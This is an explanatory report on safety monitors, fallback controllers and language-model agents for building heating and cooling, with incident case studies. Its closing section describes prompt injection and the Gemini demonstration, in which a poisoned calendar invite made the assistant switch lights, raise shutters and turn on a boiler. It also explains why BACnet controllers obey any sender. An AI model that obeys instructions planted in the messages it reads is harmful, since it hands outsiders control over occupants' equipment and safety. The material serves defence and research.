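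Jäger and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot that follows a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on real hardware. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and also when a learned controller was driving. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Computing time would hardly matter in a cooling plant, where conditions change over minutes. Knowing the plant well enough is harder, because the recoverable region, like BCOOLER's predictions, goes out of date as the equipment changes.

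The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it did so as soon as the room re-entered the recoverable region, the agent might push the temperature straight out again, and the plant would switch back and forth between controllers. A gap between the conditions for taking control and returning it prevents this. For example, the trusted controller could take over at 26 °C and keep control until the room has been below 23 °C for an hour. Gradually blending the two controllers' commands would avoid an abrupt change, but Jäger and colleagues note that conflicting commands can then cancel each other out and that such a blend is difficult to prove safe.

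### How long a server room can wait

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A server room gives off 100 kW of heat. Its thermal capacity, the energy it takes to warm the room and its contents by one degree, is 20 MJ/K, about the same as 4.8 tonnes of water. The room is at 22 °C and must not exceed 32 °C, which leaves a margin of 10 K (one kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius). If all cooling stops, the time to the limit is

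20 MJ/K × 10 K ÷ 0.1 MW = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

The fallback plant needs 15 minutes to start, because pumps must get water flowing before a chiller can run. It must therefore be triggered within about 18 minutes of the cooling stopping, when the room reaches 27.5 °C. Those 18 minutes have to cover detecting the failure, making the decision and delivering the signal. If the agent's last message arrived just as the cooling stopped, an 11-minute watchdog would use more than half of that time.

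A monitor that reads the temperature only every five minutes needs an even lower threshold. It might read 27.4 °C, just under the 27.5 °C threshold, and then 28.9 °C at the next check, which is too late. The room warms by 0.3 K a minute, so the threshold has to allow for 20 minutes of warming instead of 15, which makes it 32 − 0.3 × 20 = 26 °C.

The heat load makes a large difference:

| Heat load | Time from 22 °C to 32 °C | Latest trigger for a 15-minute start |
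|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 67 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 100 kW | 33 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 200 kW | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 250 kW | 13 minutes | Too late from the start |

If the owner doubles the number of servers and leaves the watchdog at 11 minutes, the fallback no longer protects the room, even though every part of it works as designed. At 250 kW, the backup would have to be running already, or the room would need a store of chilled water to keep it cool until the backup starts.

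The fallback must also be powerful enough to remove all the heat. If it removes only 80 of the 100 kW, the room keeps warming at 0.06 K a minute, or about one degree every 17 minutes, until someone turns off some servers. Using a single figure for thermal capacity also underestimates how fast the air warms, because air heats up much faster than walls and steel racks. Servers in a badly ventilated corner may overheat long before the room as a whole reaches its limit.

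Any attempt at a more sophisticated recovery has to fit into the same 18 minutes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) sets this kind of time limit for language-model agents that plan how a process plant should recover from a fault. Software checks each plan against the plant's interlocks and operating limits and tests it in simulation. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. The tests used a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, so they provide little evidence of how often the agents would find a good plan in a real building.

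### When "off" is unsafe

An overheating boiler burner should be switched off, but switching off is the right response for few other things in a building. If heating stays off over a winter weekend, pipes can freeze. Many medicines and vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and both freezing and warmth can ruin a vaccine, so a refrigerator that runs without stopping is as dangerous as one that has stopped. In a fire, smoke-extraction fans have to run to keep escape routes clear, while ordinary ventilation may need to stop because it can spread the smoke. Some designs override the protection that would normally stop an overheating motor, so that a smoke fan keeps running until it fails.

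To choose a safe state for each piece of equipment, engineers can work out what would happen if it stayed off, stayed on or kept its last setting, over an hour and over a weekend, with and without people inside. They then look for the least harmful state that the equipment can reach without the agent, and preferably without the network or mains power. For example, a spring in a valve motor can open a heating valve when the power fails, and a spring in a damper motor can close a damper.

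| Equipment | Danger if it simply switches off | A typical safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in an empty building | Pipes freeze | A local thermostat holds about 8 °C |
| Ventilation with a coil close to freezing | Stale air, but the coil is safe | Fan off, damper closed, heating valve open |
| Medicine store | Stock spoils within hours | A local controller holds 2–8 °C and raises an alarm |
| Smoke extraction during a fire | Smoke fills the escape routes | On, under the control of the fire alarm system |
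| Server-room cooling | Servers overheat | Backup cooling on, then an orderly shutdown of servers |

The safe state can change with conditions. An open heating valve keeps a coil from freezing in January but overheats the rooms in July. Two hazards may also require opposite actions. For example, the frost thermostat may stop a fan that the fire alarm system uses to clear smoke, so someone has to decide beforehand which signal takes priority.

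Keeping the last setting during an outage can go wrong over a whole night, though it is easy to program and usually does no harm for a few minutes. In October 2025, an AWS outage cut off the app for Eight Sleep's beds, which circulate heated or cooled water. According to a news report shared by the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, the beds stayed at whatever setting was last active. One owner's bed was nine degrees above room temperature, and Eight Sleep confirmed that it had no offline mode. AWS traced the outage to a timing error in the system that manages its internet address records. That system was conventional automation, not an AI agent.

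Other makers keep a simple controller inside the device. IsDown's *Resideo Smart Home* (2026) records that when the app for Resideo's thermostats failed for about five hours in February 2026, the company told customers they could still operate the thermostats by hand. During a two-hour outage at ecobee in March, the company's thermostats kept following their schedules and responding to manual changes, according to Pingoru's *ecobee incident* (2026). Pingoru's *Netatmo* (2026) records similar assurances from Netatmo during a server fault on 30 October. All three accounts rest on what the companies told customers during the outages, not on independent tests. But they describe the right arrangement, in which a cloud outage makes the heating less convenient to control but doesn't stop it.

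### Independence between the agent and the cut-out

Suppose an agent sends one hazardous command past the filter every 1,000 hours, and the cut-out fails to stop one in 1,000 of these commands. If the two failures are independent, a building would have an accident once every 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 hours, or about 114 years. A vendor with 1,000 such buildings would see an accident about every six weeks.

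The calculation breaks down if the fault that produces the hazardous command can also disable the cut-out. Call the share of such commands β. The accident rate is then

λ × (β + (1 − β) × p)

where λ is the rate of hazardous commands and p is the chance that the cut-out fails for reasons of its own. With λ at one per 1,000 hours, p at 1 in 1,000 and β at just 1%, the result is one accident in about 91,000 hours, eleven times as many as before. A cut-out ten times as reliable would hardly help, because the interval would only rise to about 99,000 hours. Nearly all the remaining accidents come from the shared fault, so the money is better spent on a separate sensor.

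The figure of one failure in 1,000 also depends on regular testing. Suppose a switch fails silently once in a million hours, and a technician tests it every 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. A silent fault then lasts 1,000 hours on average before a test reveals it, so the switch is out of action about one-thousandth of the time. With one test a year, it would be out of action for more than four times as long.

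A wrong sensor reading can undermine several protections at once. IsDown's *Bug impacting Smart Thermostat Premium and SmartThermostat With voice control* (2026) reports that a software fault made some ecobee thermostats show temperatures higher than the real ones from late August 2026. A frost limit in such a thermostat would use the same wrong reading and act too late. Most of the thermostats had a fix by 23 September, but for a few the fix still needed a third party's approval. The notice mentions no AI agent or harm, and the fault was in conventional automation.

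Sharing a power supply can be just as serious. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a research centre in New York State, a component failed in one uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that bridges short power cuts. All the chillers and water pumps shut down, the data centre overheated, and staff had to turn off computers to reduce the heat. The laboratory's slides on the failure don't mention AI, and they list as an open question why all three sets of chillers and pumps stopped. A fallback controller would not have helped, because it would have had no working pumps to control.

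If the watchdog and the agent share a network connection, a single failure can cut off the agent and also stop the watchdog's takeover command from reaching the fallback controller. The watchdog and the fallback controller should therefore be installed next to the equipment.

Copies of a controller are weak backups because they contain the same design errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. A mechanical thermostat would not repeat a learned agent's mistake, but a second copy of the agent, trained on the same records, probably would make it at the same moment.

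### Home thermostats without a fallback or an override

In December 2015, Nest, a thermostat maker owned by Google, sent out a software update with a bug that drained the thermostat's battery until the device shut down. The bug took about two weeks to appear, according to company co-founder Matt Rogers, as reported in AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky customers*. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* republishes an account by Nick Bilton of the New York Times, who describes waking at 4 a.m. to find his thermostat off and his baby's room at 64°F (18 °C). He had set the thermostat to 70°F (21 °C).

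Rogers confirmed the software fault, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016), and Nest said that 99.5% of its customers were back online. Green Building Advisor reported that some owners had to follow a nine-step procedure to get the device working again. The battery fault affected only second-generation thermostats, according to Fortune (2016). Its reporter had a different problem with his own thermostat, which sometimes turned the heating up from 68 to 76°F (20 to 24 °C) in the middle of the night.

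Nest's thermostat learns its users' habits, but a drained battery, not a learned choice of temperature, caused the heating failure, so it belongs with faults in conventional automation. The homes had no other device to turn on the heating. A cheap mechanical thermostat connected in parallel and set to 8 °C would have stopped the pipes freezing in an empty house, though it would not have kept a baby's room comfortable.

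In Colorado, about 22,000 customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy had joined AC Rewards, a programme that pays households for letting the company adjust their thermostats when demand is high. When a large coal-fired power station failed unexpectedly during a heat wave on 30 August 2022, Xcel raised these customers' temperature settings and blocked them from changing the settings back. One customer's thermostat stayed locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and others reported on social media that it was 88°F (31°C) in their homes, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

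Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022) reported the company's statement that the emergency adjustment was its first such use of the programme in six years. According to a more precise account by CPR News (2022), Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times before, always with a chance to override, and this was the first time it gave neither warning nor choice. A company official said the power station had failed too quickly for Xcel to give notice.

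No report of the Colorado lock-out mentions an AI agent. Xcel decided to lock the thermostats and did so by conventional remote control. It blocked overrides to protect the electricity grid, since the reduction in demand disappears if everyone cancels it, but a safe state for the grid may be unsafe for an elderly person in a hot flat. A local limit could have protected both to some extent, for example by releasing the lock in any home that reached 28 °C. An enrolment page for AC Rewards on Greater Grid promises that customers can opt out of any event at any time. The Colorado lock-out shows why such a promise needs to be built into the thermostat, where the company cannot withdraw it during an emergency.

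### Cooling failures in data centres, 2025 and 2026

Cooling problems caused 14% of data-centre outages with a significant impact, second only to power, according to Uptime Institute figures in Data Centre & Network News' *Extreme weather prompts revision of cooling strategies*. The article got the figures from Aggreko, which rents out temporary cooling. The best-documented recent failures have no reported link to an AI agent, though some are explained in more detail than others.

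In June 2026, conventional chillers serving the data centre at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, stopped working in record heat. The failure disrupted digital services and forced the hospital to move some planned appointments and procedures, according to *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

A month earlier, on 7 May, an AWS data centre in northern Virginia overheated. The company's updates, collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), explain that servers shut themselves down to protect the hardware when temperatures passed their operating thresholds. This safety interlock worked as intended, but it interrupted the service. The cooling took about 21 and a half hours to return to its earlier capacity, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other data centres in the region.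 CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* attributes the overheating to a cooling failure. Amazon had not yet explained the cooling problem when The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* appeared. Without a published cause, nobody outside the company can rule out a fault in the control software, but nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved.

In November 2025, a data centre run by CyrusOne in Aurora, Illinois, overheated, stopping trading on the exchange operator CME's markets for more than ten hours. Staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a frost, according to CyrusOne's statement in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The first repairs made matters worse, according to a confidential account reported by Bloomberg and carried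 in Carrier Management (2025). Industry executives told Bloomberg that the site lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the human errors.

Spare cooling units did not prevent the outage. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the cooling as N+2, meaning two more units than the load requires. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes the event as a single-point failure. Both descriptions can be correct because one wrong procedure can affect every tower, including the spares. Dey, citing Bloomberg, reported for Reuters that CyrusOne has since installed more backup cooling. Extra capacity would help if a chiller broke, but not necessarily if another mistake affected all the towers.

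CME also had a fallback, a second data centre near New York. According to Carrier Management, CME decided against starting the complicated transfer to it. A Simplex monitor would have compared the time left with the time needed for the transfer and acted on a rule agreed beforehand. Instead, people at CME had to decide during the outage, when moving the markets was also risky and they could still hope that the cooling would soon return.

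## Language-model agents as building operators

Cooling optimisers, frost thermostats and fallback controllers all work on numbers. Human operators also read manuals, work orders, tenants' complaints and old, abbreviated sensor names. Language-model agents can use this text too, which is the main reason to put them in a control room. They also make mistakes that numerical controllers cannot, and few people have tried them in working buildings.

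### How an agent works through a task

A language model only produces text. The agent is a program built around the model, which supplies it with information, runs the tools named in its output and feeds the results back as more text. Suppose a tenant complains that the third floor has been too warm since Monday. The agent might proceed as follows (the case is invented):

1. The program gives the model the complaint, a list of tools and some standing instructions.
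2. The model calls a tool that searches the building's documents. The search returns a drawing, which shows that air-handling unit 3 serves the floor, and a work order for a new supply-air sensor, fitted on Monday.
3. The model calls for the past week's readings. The supply air appears to be at its usual 14 °C, but the cooling valve has been less open than before and the rooms are warmer.
4. The model writes a plan, which is to check the new sensor before changing any setpoint.
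5. Another tool compares the new sensor with an older one in the same duct at night, when the plant is off. The new sensor reads three degrees low.
6. The agent drafts a work order for recalibration and proposes lowering the supply-air setpoint by three degrees until then. An hour after the change, it reads the room temperatures to see whether they have fallen.

Every tool call passes through the surrounding program, which can refuse it, so engineers can put a constraint filter there. The document search in the second step is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The answer then depends on those documents, so if the drawing is out of date and another unit now serves the third floor, every later step concerns the wrong machine.

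Li and colleagues, whose work Neubauer and colleagues review, tried part of this on real laboratory equipment. They deliberately introduced a sensor error, and their agent corrected for it using a digital twin and ready-made software tools. The twin's typical temperature error fell from 1.04 °C to 0.30 °C.

A numerical optimiser such as BCOOLER could not have read Monday's work order. It also needs people to find the right sensors and limits beforehand, and in old, badly documented buildings this often costs more than the energy savings are worth. Language models can help by translating cryptic sensor names into standard labels. In one set of tests on three real buildings and one artificial one, they scored 92–98% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. At 95%, a building with 2,000 sensors and switches would still have roughly 100 errors for somebody to find.

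The advantage shrinks when the task is already numerical. In one comparison that the review cites, specialised statistical models beat the language-model methods at short-term forecasting. A language model that helped run a hospital's chillers saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's rules. Neubauer and colleagues found from the hospital paper's methods section that the evaluation was a simulation, although the paper presents it as a field study.

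### The evidence from 66 studies

The review by Neubauer and colleagues covers 66 peer-reviewed studies from January 2023 to March 2026. It classes none as ready for routine use, three as near-term and 63 as research only. To count as ready, a system needed sustained or repeated use in normal operation under human oversight. A near-term system had shown that it could do its intended job but needed more field testing or integration work.

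The table, calculated from the review's counts, shows how researchers tested the systems. "Past data" means records collected from a real building while no model was running there. The laboratory column includes tests with users and experts, so a test counted there did not necessarily involve a model controlling equipment.

| Task | Studies | Simulation only | Past data | Laboratory or user test | Pilot in a building |
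|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating building energy models | 32 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 15 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fault diagnosis | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Comfort and occupants | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy forecasting | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Even these figures overstate the field's progress. The two control pilots are papers about the same office, so the four pilots come from three deployments. One of the others let people ask questions about a building's sensor data in ordinary language, but its model couldn't take in enough text at once to be practical. The three near-term papers also cover only two projects, the office and a system that extracts information from the documents of 13 buildings. The review team declares that some of its members helped write the paper on the document system. No study gave a model unsupervised control over anything with serious safety consequences.

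A single reviewer assigned all the ratings, and another might have rated a few studies higher or lower. That would hardly change the overall finding, because the review found no sustained deployments. A more important limitation is that the models the studies used most, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may reason better. The review also excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations, so it could have missed recent successes as well as failed deployments that nobody wrote up for a journal.

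### The office in Yokohama

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest trial of language-model control in a real building. The trial took place in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan, with seven air-conditioning units and an average of about 19 people a day.

Every two hours during the working day, software assembled a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt contained room temperatures, current setpoints, outdoor conditions, estimated power use and the occupants' comfort votes, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It also listed the model's earlier settings and what had happened in the room two hours after each. GPT-4 then proposed a setpoint for each unit, or proposed turning it off. In a second setup, an image-reading version of the model also described a floor plan that showed temperatures and where people were.

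The prompt gave the model a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C. The software ran the same request ten times and used the most common answer, and human operators checked the settings before people entered them by hand. The range was only an instruction to the model, which is weaker than a constraint filter, so the human check was the main safeguard.

Sawada and colleagues compared both arrangements with the office's usual winter setting, a constant 23 °C in automatic mode. The discomfort score summarises the votes, and a score of zero means everyone who voted was comfortable.

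| Arrangement | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 23 °C | 82.40 kWh | – | 1.180 |
| Language model | 42.92 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 |
| Language model with floor plan | 53.58 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 |

The language model saved nearly half the energy and left occupants happier than a constant 23 °C setpoint did, but that baseline was easy to beat because it ignores how people feel and whether anyone is there. The model chose lower setpoints and switched units off. In one part of the office, it responded to a vote of −1 by setting 20 °C, then turned the unit off once people voted that they were comfortable. A simple rule, such as 20 °C and off when nobody complains, might have saved much of the same energy. Sawada and colleagues tested neither a rule like that nor a numerical optimiser, so the trial can't show how much of the saving required a language model.

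The trial was also short. Neubauer and colleagues give its length as about 7.5 weeks, but that includes a gap of more than two weeks. It ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March, about five and a half weeks including weekends. The language model without the floor plan ran on 13 days. The constant setting must have run on about five days for the averages in the table to match the paper's overall average of 54.1 kWh a day, so a few unusual days could have shifted the baseline noticeably.

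Weather does not seem to explain the result. Adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present raised the model's estimated saving from 39.5 to 49.5 kWh a day, which suggests that the model ran on the colder days. However, the electricity figures come from the building owner's monthly bills, which are not well suited to comparing single days.

Adding the floor plan reduced the energy saving, perhaps because it helped the model detect occupants who had not voted. Without it, the model relied on votes to tell whether an area was in use, and could switch off the heating around these people. With it, the model kept one area at 20 °C because people were sitting there, although none of them had sent feedback. A building owner who compared only energy use would choose the version without the floor plan, which can miss such occupants.

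The models cost up to $3.62 a day to run. At an illustrative 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the version with the floor plan saved $5.76 worth of electricity, so the cost of the models would have offset more than half the savings. That cost is much less of a problem now. Sawada and colleagues report that by autumn 2024 a comparable model cost about a thirtieth of what GPT-4 had cost at the start of that year.

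The trial shows that a language model can suggest reasonable heating settings for one office in winter, with people checking them. It provides very little evidence about rare errors because it covered only 65 rounds of decisions (five a day for 13 days). A dangerous suggestion that occurs once in 1,000 rounds would probably not have appeared. The room also warmed and cooled slowly, so a poor setting did little harm before the next round.

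### Six failure modes

Neubauer and colleagues describe six recurring problems that the usual scores for accuracy and energy savings do not reveal.

Unstable reasoning means a model can give different answers to the same question, or a correct answer for a bad reason. Before the Yokohama trial, Sawada and colleagues asked GPT-4 to cool four imaginary rooms to 22 °C. In their example, it opened the cooling valve further for a room already at 19 °C than for one at 23 °C. GPT-4 ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of attempts. Taking the most common of ten answers helps with random variation but doesn't correct an error the model makes every time.

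Agents that write software can produce code that runs without errors but contains faulty logic. Suppose an agent writes a program to decide when to start cooling an office each morning. If the program matches each hour's temperature with the previous hour's occupancy, it will start the cooling an hour late. Testing may not reveal the mistake, particularly if the test records come from mild weeks when an hour made no difference.

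A similar problem affects the simulations that engineers use to plan alterations. A generated building model can run and give believable results even if its floor area or timetable is wrong. If it has the fans running seven days a week instead of the actual five, it will overstate their energy use by 40%, and an owner may buy new fans that never pay for themselves. In one series of 648 tests in the review, a language model with one or two worked examples in its prompt produced a perfect building model only 25–32% of the time. More elaborate systems did far better. A team of four agents cut an expert's work from four hours to nine minutes and produced a model that ran in all ten trials, but nobody had fully checked that the models described the building correctly.

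An agent's explanation can be persuasive and wrong. In winter, a heat pump periodically reverses to melt ice off its outdoor coil, and for a few minutes it takes heat from the building. An agent whose reference material covers only chillers might explain the readings as a refrigerant leak and send for a technician. None of the 66 studies dealt with heat pumps, although many buildings are replacing boilers with them. In the Yokohama paper, Sawada and colleagues asked three newer models for a formula to justify their settings for one afternoon. All three recommended the same settings, but one formula prioritised saving energy and the other two prioritised comfort. Each model may have reached the answer differently, but an engineer who saw only one formula could not tell whether it reflected how the model chose the settings.

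Language-model agents are too slow for some uses. When someone opens a fume cupboard in a laboratory, the extraction must increase within seconds to keep the fumes inside. The document system for 13 buildings took 5 to 20 seconds per answer. A technician with a question can wait that long, but a fume cupboard needs a local controller. The longest delays matter as well as the average, because a busy cloud service may take much longer than usual to respond.

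The last problem is that agents may depend on models that vendors can change without notice. A hospital might test an agent in the spring and find in July that it is running on a different version, which could affect its decisions considerably. When Sawada and colleagues gave the records of the 13 days to newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often output "on" for units that GPT-4 had left off. If the model runs on the building's own computers, it changes only when the owner decides to change it, and data about occupants stays on site. However, the review found no study that had tested this setup under real data protection rules.

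### The minimum deployment package

Neubauer and colleagues recommend six precautions for any language model that helps to run heating and cooling. The examples here are illustrative.

| Precaution | Example |
|---|---|
| Base answers on trusted documents, sensor lists and logs | The agent cites the page of the chiller manual it used |
| Have a person review any output that could affect safety | An engineer approves a change to the boiler sequence |
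| Enforce safety limits in ordinary code outside the model | The building management system refuses a supply-air setpoint below 12 °C |
| Keep a fallback controller or manual override that works without the model | The old timetable resumes when the cloud service fails |
| Record prompts, sources, outputs and overrides | An investigator can see which drawing the agent relied on |
| Test the particular task on data from real buildings first | The agent diagnoses 50 past faults whose causes are known |

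The third and fourth precautions are the constraint filter and fallback controller, which work the same way for a language model as for a learned optimiser. The review proposes human checks as the remedy for unfaithful explanations, but these are less dependable than they look, because a fluent but mistaken explanation might persuade a busy engineer to approve a bad command. Showing the engineer the raw sensor readings before the agent's explanation would help.

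Records help only if they are complete. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need the exact model version as well as the prompt, and even then a second run might give a different answer. Trusted documents also need an owner who removes superseded drawings. These documents are a security risk too, because a work order or manual may contain a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction.

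The package is a list of sensible measures based on weaknesses in the reviewed studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Neubauer and colleagues also say that no current prototype has a filter that enforces limits, a hard-coded fallback and an independent watchdog on the sensors. This may be a little too sweeping, since they describe one design in which a physics-based controller enforces the limits and the language model only suggests how to tune it. But that design, too, had been tested only in a one-week simulation.

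### Testing a recovery plan before using it

Vyas and colleagues have worked out in more detail how a language model could take part in control without making the final decision. Their agents plan recoveries from faults in simulated process plants. A chilled-water plant has similar pumps, valves and interlocks.

Language models run only two of the six components. Ordinary statistical software monitors the plant and detects faults. One language-model agent then chooses a target state for the plant, and another picks the commands to reach it. Both work from a knowledge graph, a database of how the equipment is connected, what each part does and which commands it accepts. A simulator tries out the commands, and a validator made mostly of fixed rules checks the result. If the plan fails, the sixth component reports the broken rule to the planning or command agent and prompts it for another plan.

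The validator checks that the plan:

- reaches an acceptable operating state without breaking an interlock or limit
- finishes within the permitted recovery time
- does not overshoot its targets too far or take too long to settle
- does not move valves and motors too fast, too far or too often

For example, if a chilled-water pump fails, the agents might propose starting the spare at full speed. The simulator shows the pressure jumping above its limit, so the validator rejects the plan and reports which limit it would exceed. The agents then propose bringing the spare up to speed over three minutes, and the system sends commands to the pump only after this second plan passes.

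In tests on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, agents using GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on the first attempt in all 60 runs. Agents using the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. All nine failures involved a weakened pump or a faulty sensor. Telling the agents the reason for a rejection often didn't help in those cases. With the faulty sensor, it fixed only a third of the runs that needed correction.

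The older model never left out a command that the plant needed. Its mistakes with the weakened pump came from switching on the main pump as well as the bypass. Of 184 commands to switch something on, 71 were unnecessary. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the command agent to the equipment in the chosen plan. This simple precaution would suit buildings well, where an agent that opens an extra damper could freeze a coil.

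Runs averaged 33 seconds with the newer model and 41 with the older one. Either time would fit easily into the 18 minutes available in the earlier server room example, but would be far too slow for the fume cupboard.

Even 60 successes in 60 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. The tests were also easier than running a real building. The monitoring software identified each fault for the agents, so the tests did not cover diagnosis, which is often the hard part. And because the plant was a simulation, the simulator that checked the plans probably matched it very closely. A real cooling plant has worn valves and undocumented alterations. If its simulator leaves out a valve that sticks half open, the validator can approve a plan that depends on closing that valve.

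### Advice or authority

The best argument for giving these agents more authority is that many buildings have nobody to act on their advice. Neubauer and colleagues note that most facility teams lack the expertise to diagnose faults and tune controls. In Yokohama, people had to enter up to 35 settings a day for one office, so a company with 100 such offices would have to enter up to 3,500. Google stopped using recommendations at its data centres for a similar reason.

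A language-model agent is also more flexible than a rule-based program. It can connect an alarm, a maintenance log and a complaint even if no engineer thought to link them. Vyas and colleagues say that adding to their system's knowledge graph could let it handle new faults, sensors and equipment without redesigning the controller. This could save a lot of work in a building that changes with every tenant.

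The shortage of operators is also an argument against autonomy, because a building without a qualified operator has nobody who can tell when the agent is running the plant badly. Much of the benefit comes from reading, which needs no power to change anything. An agent that finds the right manual page, explains an alarm or cleans up sensor names can save hours of skilled work, and its errors do little harm if a person checks them. For these reasons, Neubauer and colleagues favour advisory roles and name five worth trying now: tidying sensor names, answering questions from documents, helping with building models, explaining the decisions of conventional controllers and supporting technicians' training.

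On present evidence they are right about most equipment. For minor settings, a reasonable middle course is to let the agent move an office setpoint by a degree or two, have ordinary software enforce that range, and send anything else to a person. The Yokohama results make this worth trying in more offices, but they do not justify letting an agent sequence boilers or control the air supply to an operating theatre, where a mistake is much more serious and nobody has run a comparable trial.

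Commercial products may already be ahead of the published research. Honeywell is testing Forge Cognition, which has an autonomous mode, at several sites. The review would have missed such trials because it excluded vendor demonstrations and stopped in March 2026. The existence of an autonomous mode does not show how often customers use it or for which equipment. A useful trial report would state how many commands the agent proposed, how many the filter rejected and how many the operators reversed. It would also compare the agent with a well-tuned conventional controller on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did with BCOOLER.

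## Access rights and instructions from outsiders

Building operators get many requests from people who have no authority over the plant, such as a tenant who wants a warmer room or a contractor who wants a fan stopped. A language-model agent is less reliable than an engineer at reading such a request without obeying it, because it receives its operator's instructions and the outsider's message as one stretch of text. This leaves it open to prompt injection, in which an attacker without a password plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email, a work order or a doctored manual. BCOOLER was not exposed to prompt injection because its inputs were sensor readings.

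In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the website's database. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next word or word fragment from all the text so far. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Google has also written that it is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside.

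David C advises limiting what a deceived model can do. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can only read temperature records could leak or misreport them, while one that can stop every fan in a building could leave it without ventilation. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

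### The Gemini smart-home demonstration

Gemini, Google's language-model assistant, can read a user's calendar and operate devices in their home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation from an outsider could make Gemini operate those devices when the user asked about their calendar. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that the attack turned off the lights, raised the shutters on four windows and turned on a boiler in a Tel Aviv flat.

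The researchers staged this test using only their own accounts, and Google told WIRED that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws. Google also argued that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add calendar events. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks used emails or shared documents instead. The dispute matters less for a building, because an agent that handles tenants' complaints has to accept messages from unknown senders.

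Nassi and colleagues rated each attack by combining its likelihood with its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect. They then re-estimated the risk, assuming the defences they recommend were in place.

| Action | Worst effect | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical, for privacy | Critical | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |
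| Switching the lights | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |

The paper describes opened windows, while WIRED describes raised shutters. The difference matters for burglary, but the critical rating came from the chance that someone could photograph the occupants, which a raised shutter also allows. The last column is a forecast that assumes the defences would make every attack "unlikely" instead of "very likely". The ratings are for a private home, and an unwanted boiler command in a hospital's plant room could be much more serious.

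The researchers reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. In a statement printed with the paper, Google said it had begun requiring explicit user approval for potentially risky operations, including device control. It said it had also improved its filters for malicious instructions and suspicious links, then rerun the original attacks and many variations in internal tests. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists user confirmation as one of five layers of protection. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes a second demonstration that got past the safeguards and again reached home devices. It was reported to Google in August 2025, and the flaw was patched that November.

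### Why many controllers obey any sender

Much of the equipment that agents control cannot refuse a command from the wrong source. Building equipment often communicates through BACnet, a protocol (a shared set of message rules) that lets devices of different makes work together. It first appeared in 1995, when cybersecurity was not yet a concern in building automation, according to Beckhoff's *BACnet as a secure standard in building automation* (2023). *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022) attributes most of the weaknesses in BACnet's design to a lack of authentication (proof of who sent a message) and encryption.

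On most BACnet networks, any connected device can read values, change them and issue commands, according to *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026). The paper also cites a count of roughly 31,000 internet-connected BACnet devices in the United States. *A Unified View of IoT And CPS Security and Privacy* (2022) describes a test in which researchers turned the actuator on a Siemens controller simply by sending the controller commands.

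*Machine Learning Based Network Vulnerability Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things* (2019) reports that industrial sites almost never used BACnet's newer encryption options, because they had to stay compatible with existing devices. A more recent extension, BACnet Secure Connect, encrypts messages and uses digital certificates to check which devices are communicating. This would keep out an unknown laptop but would not stop a prompt injection, because the harmful command would come from the agent's own computer, with a valid certificate.

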